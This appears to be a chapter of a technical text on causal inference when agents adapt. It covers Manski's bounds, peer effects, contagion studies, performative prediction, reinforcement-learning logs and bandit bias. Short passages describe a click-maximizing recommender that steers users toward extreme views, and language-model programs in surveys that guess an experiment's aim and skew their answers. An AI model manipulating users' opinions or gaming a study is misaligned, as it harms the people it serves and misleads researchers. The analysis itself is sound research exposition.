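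The economist Charles Manski recommends asking first what the records imply with no assumptions about how people choose. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, describes the result as a range of possible effects, which narrows as the researcher adds assumptions. Suppose that pay, measured from what everybody earns without the course, must lie between −1 and 2. The records show what the takers earn with the course (2) and what the others earn without it (0). Each missing average could be anywhere in the range, so

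average with the course: between 0.5 and 2

average without it: between −0.5 and 1

and the effect lies between −0.5 and 2.5. Such a range always includes zero, because records alone can never rule out that two treatments have the same results. If we add that people chose whatever paid them more, then nobody who stayed away missed a gain, and the upper limit falls to 1.5. Here it helps to know that agents produced the data.

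But people may not know what they would gain. Manski calls young people who are deciding whether to stay at school "adolescent econometricians", because they can see what graduates earn but not what the same graduates would have earned without a degree. He is also sceptical of the selection models that econometricians developed in the 1970s, the best known of which are James Heckman's. These models describe the choice and the outcome together, and use assumptions about unmeasured factors to correct for differences between people who choose an option and those who don't. Manski considers those assumptions no less suspect than the assumption that people choose at random.

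None of this violates ICM so far, because the same numbers would result from a fixed rule that gainers take the course and losers don't. Now suppose a better teacher adds £1.50 to what everybody earns after the course. The former losers would now gain 50p, so they sign up too, and the rule for who takes the course has changed because the course's effect on pay has changed.

### Students who affect one another's marks

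Students at the same school tend to get similar marks, perhaps because they influence one another. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asks when records of behaviour can reveal this influence. With a single measured characteristic, his linear model is

y = α + βE(y | x) + γz + u

where y is a student's mark, z the student's ability, x the school, E(y | x) the school's average mark and u everything else, which averages zero whatever the school and the ability. The influence of schoolmates' marks is β. Averaging both sides within a school and solving for the average mark gives

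E(y | x) = (α + γE(z | x)) / (1 − β)

The average that is supposed to influence the students is made up of their own marks. Manski called this the reflection problem, because someone who knew nothing about optics could watch a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which was causing the other to move.

Suppose that average ability is zero and the average mark is 60 in every school. The records fit α = 60 with no influence and α = 30 with β = 0.5 equally well, because 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60. Or suppose that all students in a school have the same ability, and that marks rise by two points for each extra unit of ability. Then each unit of ability may add two points by itself, or one point that mutual influence doubles.

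β can be estimated if ability varies both between schools and within them. If a student with one more unit of ability scores one point more than a schoolmate, γ is 1. If a school with one more unit of average ability scores two points more on average, then 1/(1 − β) = 2 and β = 0.5. Even this calculation assumes that able schoolmates help only through their marks. If they help by asking good questions in class, so that each unit of average ability adds a point directly, β could be zero. The calculation also fails if abler students go to schools with better teachers.

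The researcher must also know who influences whom. Manski proves that researchers cannot infer from records of behaviour how people form their reference groups or, if the groups are unknown, whether social effects exist. For example, if a researcher assumes that students are influenced by others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will always be consistent with marks that follow the group's average, with no direct effect of ability. Manski thinks this is why many economists can still regard social effects as spurious while sociologists regard them as fundamental. He mentions two other sources of evidence, experiments that assign people to groups at random and interviews about why people act as they do.

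If students do influence one another, the assumption of no interference fails. Suppose that β = 0.5 and that tutoring adds one point to a student's mark directly. A school tutors a random half of its students. The average mark rises by

0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1

of which each student, tutored or not, receives half a point through the others. Tutored students therefore gain 1.5 points and the rest gain 0.5. The difference between them is one point, but tutoring everybody would have raised every mark by two. Random assignment has removed confounding without removing this error. To find the effect of tutoring everybody, the experimenter can assign whole schools at random, as long as students at different schools don't influence one another.

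Interference can also occur without adaptation, because β may stay the same whatever happens. But if the school starts to grade on a curve, so that one student's success lowers another's grade, students may stop helping one another, which would lower β. The new grading rule would then have changed the rule by which students respond to their schoolmates, which violates ICM.

### Friends who were already alike

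People usually have more choice over who their friends are than over who their schoolmates are. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) consider why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example might have inspired him, which is contagion. They might instead have become friends because both love thrills, which is an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. Stopping Joey would help to stop Ian only if there is contagion.

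Let X be a person's unmeasured traits, Y the person's behaviour, and A the friendship. Even without contagion, there is a path

Joey's earlier Y ← Joey's X → A ← Ian's X → Ian's later Y

Two arrows meet at A, so the path is open when A is known, just as knowing that the lawn was wet connected the rain to the sprinkler. A researcher who studies pairs of friends has already fixed A. Shalizi and Thomas show that neither recording earlier behaviour nor assuming that all the relationships are linear closes the path. The unconfoundedness assumption therefore fails again.

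*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weight then changes because of their injuries. To see how much apparent influence a shared cause can create, suppose half the population has a hidden trait that raises the chance of becoming obese from 10% to 30%, and four in five friendships are between people of the same type. Even if friends don't influence each other, people whose friend becomes obese have a 23% chance of becoming obese themselves, compared with 19% for the rest, so the friend's obesity seems to raise the risk by about a fifth. If the chance without the trait is 5% instead of 10%, the apparent increase is about 40%.

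The best-known dispute about this concerns *The spread of obesity in a large social network over 32 years* (2007), by Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler. The study used repeated examinations of 12,067 people in the Framingham Heart Study between 1971 and 2003, and concluded that obesity appears to spread through social ties. *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) then applied standard methods from this literature to conditions that friends are unlikely to pass on, using data on 4,300 to 5,400 American adolescents.

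| Condition | Who had it first | Apparent increase | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Friend | 57% in chance | 6% to 123% |
| Obesity | Adult sibling | 40% in chance | 21% to 60% |
| Obesity | Spouse | 37% in chance | 7% to 73% |
| Acne | Friend | 62% in odds | −9% to 189% |
| Headaches | Friend | 47% in odds | −7% to 133% |

Height seemed contagious too, with a coefficient of 0.18 on the friend's height (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.26). When Cohen-Cole and Fletcher adjusted for the adolescents' environment, all three effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

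Christakis and Fowler replied in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011) that the results for acne and headaches had never been significant at the usual 5% level. The intervals in the table confirm this, but the interval for height excludes zero by a wide margin. They answered that the adolescents had reported their own heights, and that friends might share habits of diet, exercise or smoking that affect growth. This is possible, but if even height can be contagious, it is hard to think of an outcome that could show the method to be wrong.

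Some of their defences of the obesity result are stronger than others. Their model controlled for the friend's earlier weight, which helps if people choose friends of similar weight. They admit that it doesn't help if, for example, people who secretly plan to lose weight seek one another out. The association did not weaken even when friends lived hundreds of miles apart, and immediate neighbours showed no association. Both findings count against a shared local environment as the explanation, but they don't rule out people choosing similar friends, because similar people can remain friends after one of them moves away.

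They relied most on the direction of friendship. If Mark names John as a friend and John doesn't name Mark, John should influence Mark more than Mark influences John, whereas a new fast-food restaurant would affect them both. Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, tested this on the adolescents' body-mass index. The coefficient was 0.033 for a friend the person had named and 0.002 for someone who had named the person, each with a standard error of 0.014. Only the first differs significantly from zero. But the difference between them could easily be due to chance, since it is 0.031 with a standard error of about 0.020 if the estimates are roughly independent.

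Shalizi and Thomas show that even a real gap between the two directions would not establish influence. They simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody, a hidden trait drove behaviour, and people preferred to name friends near the middle of the trait's range. The difference between the two directions was positive in about 77% of the runs, rather than the expected half. But the estimated influence of the named friend was below zero in 4,010 runs, so the simulation undermines the argument from direction without reproducing the Framingham result.

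A more useful question is how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result away. *Social Contagion Theory* quotes an analysis by Tyler VanderWeele, who judged the findings on obesity and quitting smoking "reasonably robust", those on happiness and loneliness somewhat less so, and those on height, acne and headaches easy to explain away. It also cites simulations by Iwashyna and others in which a similar regression reliably detected influence even when people chose friends based on a hidden trait. Some contagion of obesity therefore seems plausible, but its size is very uncertain. The interval starts at 6%, so the effect could be small, and the interval doesn't account for any bias from homophily.

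Contagion can also make a trait look like a cause. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people start with random choices and then keep copying their neighbours, who are mostly of the same social type. After a while, people's types predict their choices, although type has no effect on choice. In one run, the association became significant in one direction and later in the other. A sociologist who surveyed these people at either time could have wrongly concluded that their type influenced their choices.

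Records can identify contagion if they include either the traits that affect behaviour or those that affect the choice of friends. If the records have neither, Shalizi and Thomas suggest splitting the network at random into halves and testing whether one half's past helps to predict the other half's present, then averaging the results over many splits. This avoids selecting pairs by friendship, but they warn that the test may have very little power. Experiments are better where they are possible, and *Social Contagion Theory* cites a randomized trial on 61 million Facebook users that found significant influence between people.

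Homophily and contagion are compatible with ICM as long as people's rules for choosing friends stay the same. The case of the secret dieters is not compatible if they seek one another out because they expect company to help. If they learned that friends had no effect on weight, they would stop seeking one another out, so their rule for choosing friends depends on the strength of contagion.

### Predictions that change their target

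A lender that predicts a high risk of default will charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The assumption that fails is that the data would have been the same whichever model was in use. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of the data once people are subject to that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a case z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

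θ* minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*)

A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it helps to produce, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. This objective takes into account that a different model would have produced different data.

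For the lender, let θ be the predicted default rate for a group of similar borrowers, and suppose that the actual rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ. A prediction of 10% leads to an actual rate of 15%. After retraining on this result, the model predicts 15%, and the actual rate rises to 17.5%. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 20%. This prediction is stable and perfectly accurate, but half of the defaults would not have happened if the lender had predicted no risk.

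The stable model isn't the optimal one either. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss works out at

0.1 + 0.3θ

which is 0.16 at the stable point and only 0.10 if the lender predicts that nobody will default. That prediction is wrong about one borrower in ten, but it has the smaller average error because fewer borrowers default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which fits the model to people's behaviour, from steering, which changes the behaviour. Steering helps the borrowers here, but only because solvent borrowers happen to be easier to predict. Retraining can also do much worse than in this example. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for a stable point converge to the model with the highest expected loss.

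Once the lender's model has settled, its records contain only one prediction, 20%, so they can't be used to estimate how defaults depend on the prediction. The model's accuracy isn't evidence that its predictions have no effect on defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Stable systems may also be common, since *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm converges to stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

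The rounds before the model settled are more informative. Predictions of 10% and 15% led to default rates of 15% and 17.5%, which gives the correct slope of 0.5 if nothing else changed between the rounds. A lender could avoid this assumption by using different predictions for randomly chosen groups at the same time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also review performative power, which measures how far a platform can steer people through its predictions.

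Some systems have no stable point. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, doctors often predict an illness to prevent it. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, and treatment lowers their risk from 40% to 20%. If the model predicts 40%, the clinic treats them, and the new records show a risk of 20%. The retrained model then predicts 20%, the clinic stops treating, and the risk returns to 40%. If the records show who received treatment, and some high-risk patients went untreated, the model can instead predict the risk without treatment.

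Performative prediction can occur without anyone responding strategically. The lender's borrowers may default simply because they can't afford the interest. ICM still fails, because each round of retraining makes the prediction rule depend on how borrowers react to it. Borrowers often adapt as well. If a credit score rewards old accounts, people will keep accounts open that they no longer need. Perdomo and colleagues treat this behaviour, known as strategic classification, as a special case of their framework.

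D(θ) doesn't separate the two explanations. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction assumes that people's responses are smooth, whereas other models start from people's goals. This lets researchers estimate D(θ) without knowing those goals. But if a new law changes what borrowers gain from a good score, the old estimate may no longer hold, for the same reason Lucas gave about economic models.

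### A recommender that learns how opinions change

Kenton and colleagues model the recommender discussed earlier, which maximizes predicted clicks, with five variables: the user's initial opinion, a model of that opinion, the recommendation, the user's opinion afterwards, and the predicted number of clicks. Their example addresses a worry that such systems push users towards extreme views because users with extreme views are easier to predict.

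Suppose a user visits twice. Moderate articles have a 50% chance of a click on each visit, for an expected total of 1.0. Extreme articles have only a 30% chance on the first visit, but they change the user's opinion, which raises the chance to 80% on the second. The expected total is 1.1, so a system whose click model has been fitted to such users recommends extreme articles. If opinions didn't change, extreme articles would have a 30% chance both times, for a total of 0.6, and the system would recommend moderate ones. The system's policy therefore depends on how users' opinions respond to what they read, even though it never observes the changed opinion of the user it is serving.

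Kenton and colleagues see this dependence as a sign that the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The dependence would disappear if the designers calculated the clicks from users' initial opinions, using a procedure that didn't learn from users' reactions.

The dependence also biases estimates of how extreme articles affect opinions. If the system trains separately in each country, it will recommend these articles mainly where they change opinions most. Their average effect on the users who saw them will then overstate their effect on everyone else, just as the average gain of people who chose the training course overstated its effect on those who didn't.

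### Programs among the people

Language models can answer questionnaires and run social media accounts, so some of the "people" in social records may be programs. Suppose that a fifth of the answers in a survey experiment come from programs, and that reading an argument raises people's support for a policy by 10 points. If the programs don't respond to the argument, the researcher will measure an effect of 8 points. If they infer what the experiment is testing and report 30 points more support after reading the argument, the researcher will measure 14. Neither estimate is confounded, because the researcher chose at random who saw the argument, but both misstate the effect on people because they average over people and programs.

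A thousand social media accounts that run the same model with similar instructions will react alike to the same news, even without reading one another's posts. If the accounts also follow one another, a researcher may mistake this similarity for contagion, because the shared model acts as a hidden trait. An update to the model would change all the accounts at once. If each account's posting rule counts as a separate mechanism, ICM's no-information condition also fails, because knowing one account's rule gives information about the others'. Recording which model runs each account would remove much of the problem.

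None of those accounts needs to adapt to anything. But if an operator rewrites an account's instructions whenever readers lose interest, the account and its operator together form an agent, and the posting rule depends on how readers respond.

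## Trajectories recorded while a reinforcement learning agent learns

A computer can record everything a learning program observes, each action it takes and the probability with which it chose that action, which is far more than a survey can record about a person. A complete log avoids much of the confounding in records of people, because the researcher knows what every choice depended on. But the program keeps changing its policy in response to its results, which limits what researchers can infer even from a complete log.

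### One log, many policies

During training, a program alternates between acting and learning. It begins with a policy π₀, often close to random, and uses it to collect data. A learning rule F then computes a new policy from the data so far,

πₖ₊₁ = F(πₖ, data collected with π₀, …, πₖ)

and the program goes back to acting. The environment's rules for the next state and the reward shape the data, so they also shape every policy after π₀.

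On-policy methods update the policy using only runs of the current policy. Off-policy methods can also use runs of earlier policies or of other agents, and many keep these runs in a replay buffer. The standard buffer is a queue in which each new record replaces the oldest once the buffer is full. A full buffer of 100,000 steps holds records from a hundred policies if the policy changes every 1,000 steps.

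A log from a frozen policy, which would generally not count as an agent on its own, is simpler than a training log. All the actions follow one rule, P(action | state), which a researcher can estimate by counting how often the program took each action in each state. In a training log, the same count may describe a rule that the program never followed. If the program turned right half the time early in training and always turned right later, the count might give a 75% probability of turning right.

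Mixing policies can also make a harmless choice look important. Suppose that a maze has two junctions. The first choice makes no difference, while the second pays 1 for turning right and 0 for turning left. Early in training, the program chooses at random at both junctions. Later it always turns right at the second, and it has also drifted into turning left at the first 90% of the time, which costs it nothing. If the log contains equally many early and late runs, the average payment after each first choice is

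left: (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82

right: (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.58

Turning left seems to be worth an extra 0.24 because the stage of training affects both the first choice and the reward. A researcher can avoid this error by comparing only runs of the same policy, or by analyzing one step at a time. Both first choices lead to the same second junction, where turning right always earns a reward of 1. Methods such as Q-learning also work one step at a time, which is partly why they can learn from old data. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the reward and the estimated value of the next state.

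Whether a training log violates ICM depends on what the researcher compares. Suppose that, in the rooms with ice (p = 0.75) and cheese that is mostly on one side, a program starts by choosing sides at random and ends by taking the better side nine times in ten. In a comparison across rooms, the early policies weaken the dependence between policy and cheese, because they are the same in every room and so give no information about the cheese. If half of the log is early and half is late, a move to the right in a randomly drawn record makes the odds only 7 to 3 that the cheese is mostly on the right, compared with 9 to 1 if the whole log is late.

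Within one room, the cheese stays where it is while the policy changes. If the cheese is mostly on the right, the share of moves to the right rises from 50% to 90%, but the success rate stays at 70% for moves to the right and 30% for moves to the left. Only one factor of the true graph, P(D), changes. Both factors of the reversed graph change, since overall success rises from 50% to 66% and the share of successes that followed a move to the right rises from 70% to 95%. Perry and colleagues' method of counting changes therefore finds the correct direction here, unlike in a comparison of trained programs across rooms.

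### When logged actions count as interventions

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, distinguishes "seeing", in which a learner passively observes, from "doing", in which it acts and sees the result. It classes reinforcement learning as doing. Someone who reads the agent's log afterwards is only seeing, but can often work out the effects of the actions as well as the agent could.

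The program's action depends on the state, on its weights and on random numbers. The weights come from earlier data. If the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next, then those earlier data can affect the next state only through the current state and action. The random numbers affect only the action. Once we know the state, the action and the next state therefore have no common cause, and

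P(next state | state, do(action)) = P(next state | state, action)

Anyone can estimate the proportion on the right-hand side from the log, no matter how many policies produced the actions or how closely training fitted those policies to the environment. Training can violate ICM without violating unconfoundedness.

This argument requires the log to contain every input that affected the action and could also affect the result. The environment must also stay the same, or the log must show when it changed. If a game's designers make the opponent weaker halfway through training, the actions that the program chose more often later will look better than they are, just as turning left did at the first junction. Finally, the program must have tried the action in that state. This condition, called positivity, often fails late in training, when the policy has nearly stopped varying.

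Treating a new kind of action as one of those in the log is harder to justify. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) describes an experienced science fiction writer who learns from sales data that romances sell better. The causal model may correctly predict sales under do(genre = romance), but this writer may not know how to write a good romance. Similarly, a robot's log records what happened when its controller closed the gripper on a cup, but an engineer who closes the gripper by hand may squeeze harder.

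Johnston and colleagues prove that a decision maker can treat such actions as interventions on a recorded variable under three conditions. The first, precedent, is that somebody has already taken every action under consideration, in all the circumstances that might arise, and the data include the results. The second is that the data show a certain conditional independence. The third is technical, and they justify it with a version of ICM in which mechanisms are at least not deterministic functions of one another. A fully trained policy comes close to violating this assumption, since the environment largely determines which policy is best. For a complete training log, it is safer to rely on knowing how the program chose its actions than on a pattern of independence in the data.

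### Inputs missing from the log

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when the log leaves out something that the policy saw. In their confounded Markov decision process, the environment draws a hidden quantity Uₜ at every step, and

action: Xₜ = f_X(Sₜ, Uₜ)

reward: Yₜ = f_Y(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ)

next state: Sₜ₊₁ = f_S(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ)

where S is the recorded state. If U affects both the action and what follows, P(next state | state, action) no longer gives the effect of the action.

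The main example is the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. An expert program that sees the whole screen plays the game, and a second program learns from a record in which the opponent's side is masked. The expert tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre look better in the masked record than they are.

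To see by how much, suppose that the opponent is in a corner half the time. A shot to the centre wins the point with probability 0.8 if the opponent is in a corner and 0.1 otherwise. The expert plays this shot 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. The record then shows a success rate of

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

but a learner who always played to the centre would win only

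0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

of the points. More games would only make the estimate of 0.73 more precise.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to calculate the worst result that the record allows. Their lower bound on the value of an action x in state s is

P(x | s) × (average reward + γ × value of the next state) + P(not x | s) × (a + γ × value of the worst state)

where a is the lowest possible reward and γ discounts later rewards. Where the expert took action x, the formula uses what happened. Where the expert did something else, it assumes the worst, as Manski's lower limit does for people who did not take the training course. In the single-shot example the expert plays to the centre half the time, so the bound is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.365. This is below the true value of 0.45, as it should be, and well below the misleading 0.73.

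Li and colleagues built this bound into a deep Q-network (DQN), an off-policy method in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. In masked Pong, their program played about as well as the expert, while standard DQN programs trained on the same records never learned to play effectively. They report that their method also beat standard DQN in all twelve Atari games they adapted. But a standard program that learned by playing masked Pong itself, and so had no confounded records, failed too. Confounding may therefore explain only part of the difference, since Pong is hard to learn with half the screen hidden, even without confounding.

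The expert in these experiments had finished training, but a training log can lack inputs in the same way. For example, a policy with memory may act on an observation from ten steps earlier. A log that keeps whole runs in order still contains that observation, but a replay buffer that stores separate transitions, each with only the current screen, does not. Engineers may also save only a compressed version of the program's observations, or let a human operator take over in difficult moments without recording why. Each omission creates confounding if the missing information also helps to predict the result.

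### Policy confounding

A program can also discard an input by itself. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a small maze in which a program sees a green or purple signal only at the start. It gains 1 for finishing at the goal of the same colour, loses 1 for finishing at the other, and loses a small amount for every step. The program can remember earlier observations and always sees where it is.

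After training, the agent takes the upper route to the green goal if the signal was green and the lower route to the purple goal if it was purple. From the second step onwards, its position therefore reveals the signal, which it would not if the agent moved at random. If each colour is equally likely, logs from different policies would show the following.

| Runs in the log | Chance that the signal was green, on the upper route | Average final reward at the green goal |
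|---|---|---|
| Trained program only | 1 | 1 |
| Four trained runs for each random one | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Random movement only | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at positions and rewards in the trained program's log would conclude that the green goal always gives a reward of 1. If we placed the program at that goal regardless of the signal, it would receive a reward of 1 half the time and −1 half the time.

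Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that a program uses, such as its position. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy visits. The right side considers every state with the same value of Φ, including those that the policy never visits.

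This is ordinary confounding by the signal, which affects both where the program goes and which goal gives the reward. P(reward | signal, position) is the same under every policy, so a researcher who conditions on the signal avoids the error. But the trained program never reaches the green goal after a purple signal. If the log contains only its runs, positivity fails, and a researcher can't tell even from a complete record whether the reward depends on the signal, the position or both.

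The program learns from the same data. On its usual routes, it can do just as well without remembering the signal, so its neural network may stop using it. Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the program from one route to the other. They trained programs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy method, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. At first, performance improved on both the original maze and the icy one. Performance on the icy maze then fell as the programs settled into particular routes, because those that slid onto the other route could no longer reliably choose the right goal.

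Programs trained with DQN continued to do well on the ice with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps, but with a buffer of 10,000 they got worse too. The programs gradually stopped exploring over the first 20,000 steps, so after step 30,000 the small buffer contained no random choices. The large buffer would have kept some until step 120,000. Comparing the two buffer sizes gives better evidence about the role of the data than comparing PPO with DQN, which differ in much more than the records they use. It also suggests that a large buffer only delays the problem, since a buffer of any size eventually discards its early runs.

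Continued exploration helped too. When 10% of a DQN program's choices stayed random throughout training, even the small buffer was enough. Replacing 20% of a PPO program's actions with random ones worked in this maze but not in a second one, where the program had to collect a key and then open a door at the far end of a corridor. In training it always started near the key, but in the test it started near the door. Even with the random actions, a program that starts near the key probably seldom gets close to the door without the key, so it rarely needs to check whether it has it.

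All these experiments used very small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem occurs in realistic settings. But they cite earlier reports of programs that relied on timers, their own posture or the sequence of their previous actions.

In a later paper, Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that a common part of training partly corrects for policy confounding. Many methods judge an action by its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the average for its situation:

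A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Here Q is the expected total reward after action a in the full state s, and V is the average over all the states that look the same to the program. Suau proves that the advantage equals

(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives)

so that common cases get small values and rare ones large values. Suppose that a program near the door has the key in 95% of runs, that going on to the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, and that the program always goes on. The average is 0.95, so the advantage is 0.05 with the key and −0.95 without it. Multiplied by how often each case occurs, both come to 0.0475 in size. The rare case then has as much influence on learning as the common one, whereas without the correction its value of 0 would have had none.

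Unlike programs trained with Q alone, programs trained with advantages coped with unusual routes in Suau's experiments. But advantages are at most a partial solution. PPO normally uses them too, and it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau also finds that the results depend on details such as how many runs go into each update. And if the program always has the key when it reaches the door, the log contains no rare cases to give more weight to.

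### The bias of adaptive sampling

Averages computed from a learning program's records can be systematically wrong even when no inputs are missing and there is only one state. Problems with one state and several actions are called bandits, after slot machines, and each action is called an arm. Suppose each of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A program pulls each arm once, then pulls the arm that did better, choosing at random if they tied. The first two pulls have four equally likely results.

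| First results (arm 1, arm 2) | Chance that arm 1 gets the third pull | Expected sample mean of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the second row, for example, the third pull has an expected reward of 0.5, so the expected mean is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The average of the last column is 0.4375, below the arm's true mean of 0.5.

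Good and bad luck on the first pull affect an arm's average differently. If the arm gives a reward, the program tends to pull it again, and the new result brings the average back towards its true value. If the arm gives none while the other one does, the program abandons it, and its average stays at zero.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the expected sample mean of every arm is at or below its true mean for any program that meets two conditions. First, a better record for an arm never makes the program less likely to choose it, other things being equal. Second, when the program passes over an arm, that arm's results do not affect which of the others it chooses. Many standard bandit algorithms meet both conditions. The expected sample mean equals the true mean only if the number of pulls does not depend on the arm's own results.

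The bias does not always disappear as the log grows. In simulations with three arms, Nie and colleagues found that the bias of the best arm quickly approached zero under an algorithm that kept returning to arms it had rarely tried. Under a greedy algorithm, which always pulls the arm with the highest average so far, the bias levelled off below zero. The greedy algorithm sometimes stops pulling the best arm after a few bad results and never returns to it.

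Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the exact size of the bias:

E[sample mean] − true mean = −Cov(sample mean, number of pulls) / E[number of pulls]

In the example, the covariance is 0.09375 and the expected number of pulls is 1.5, so the bias is −0.0625. An arm's expected total reward is its true mean times its expected number of pulls. A researcher with many independent logs can therefore remove the bias by dividing the arm's total reward across all logs by its total number of pulls. In the example this gives 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, the true mean. Averaging the separate sample means would still give 0.4375.

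The same result explains why the bias is consistent with the earlier argument that P(next state | state, action) is recoverable from a complete log. The policy doesn't change this conditional distribution, but the number of trials used to estimate it from one log depended on the results of those trials.

Shin and colleagues object that it is misleading to say simply that adaptive data have a negative bias, because Nie and colleagues' theorem concerns an arm and a stopping time that the researcher chose in advance. If the researcher instead reports the arm with the highest average, the bias can be positive. In the example, the expected average of the better-looking arm after three pulls is

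(1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.6875

so the same three pulls understate each arm by 0.0625 and overstate the apparent winner by 0.1875. Stopping when the results look good has a similar effect. If someone pulls one of these arms until it first pays out, its expected average is about 0.69. An engineer who stops training when the scores are high, and reports the scores of the best version, should therefore expect lower scores when people use it.

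### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

Analysts can also remove the bias if the program's choices are partly random and the log records their probabilities. Suppose the leading arm now gets the third pull with probability 0.8 and the other arm with probability 0.2, with ties split evenly. The expected sample mean of arm 1 rises to 0.4625, still below the true mean of 0.5.

Now divide the result of the third pull by the probability with which the program chose the arm, and count it as zero if the program chose the other one. For arm 1 the estimate is

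Z = (1 if the program chose arm 1, otherwise 0) × result / probability of choosing arm 1

The expected value of Z is 0.5 whether arm 1 leads, trails or is tied. If it leads, the program chooses it 80% of the time and Z is then the result times 1.25, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.5. If it trails, the program chooses it 20% of the time and Z is then the result times 5, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5. When an arm trails by chance, the larger weight on its few pulls makes up for the additional pulls it would have received if the program had chosen the arms equally often.

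Averaging Z with the first pull gives an unbiased estimate, but it varies widely. If arm 1 gives no reward at first, trails, gets the third pull anyway and then gives a reward, the estimate of its mean is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, although the true value can't exceed 1. The weighted estimate's mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, is about 0.32, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary sample mean. For a single small log, the sample mean is therefore the better estimate, despite its bias. Weighting is more useful with many logs, or with a long one whose probabilities never get very small, because its errors then average out, while the sample mean's bias might not.

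The method fails if a probability is zero. Under the original rule, arm 1 never gets the third pull when it trails, so Z is zero in that case instead of 0.5 on average, and its expected value overall is

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375

The program never makes the pull in question, so no calculation divides by zero. But this also means that no recorded result can represent the missing ones, and giving more weight to other pulls can't make up for their absence.

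The same weights can estimate how well a new policy would have performed, using runs recorded under an old one. Each run's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so these weights can become extreme. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, for instance, each token (a word or part of a word) is one step, and the model computes its probability as it writes. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and a newer version of the model is 1% more likely to choose each of them. The weight of that answer is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If the system never samples very unlikely tokens, positivity also fails for any answer that contains one.

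### Intervals that account for adaptive choices

The ordinary 95% confidence interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the sample mean being roughly normally distributed, which adaptive sampling can prevent.

Much recent work starts from a condition that Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei published in 1982. An algorithm is stable if, as the total number of pulls T grows, the number of times it pulls each arm approaches a figure that does not depend on luck:

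N_a / N*_a → 1, with N*_a → ∞

Here N_a is the actual number of pulls of arm a, and N*_a is a fixed number for each T. If an algorithm is stable, ordinary intervals are correct for large T even though it chose its pulls adaptively.

Some efficient algorithms are unstable. UCB-1, which is stable, adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 log T / n) for an arm with n pulls so far, which favours arms that the program has tried less often. Another algorithm, MOSS, reduces the bonus for arms with many pulls, and so has a smaller worst-case regret, the reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, prove that MOSS and eight related algorithms are unstable when all the arms are equally good.

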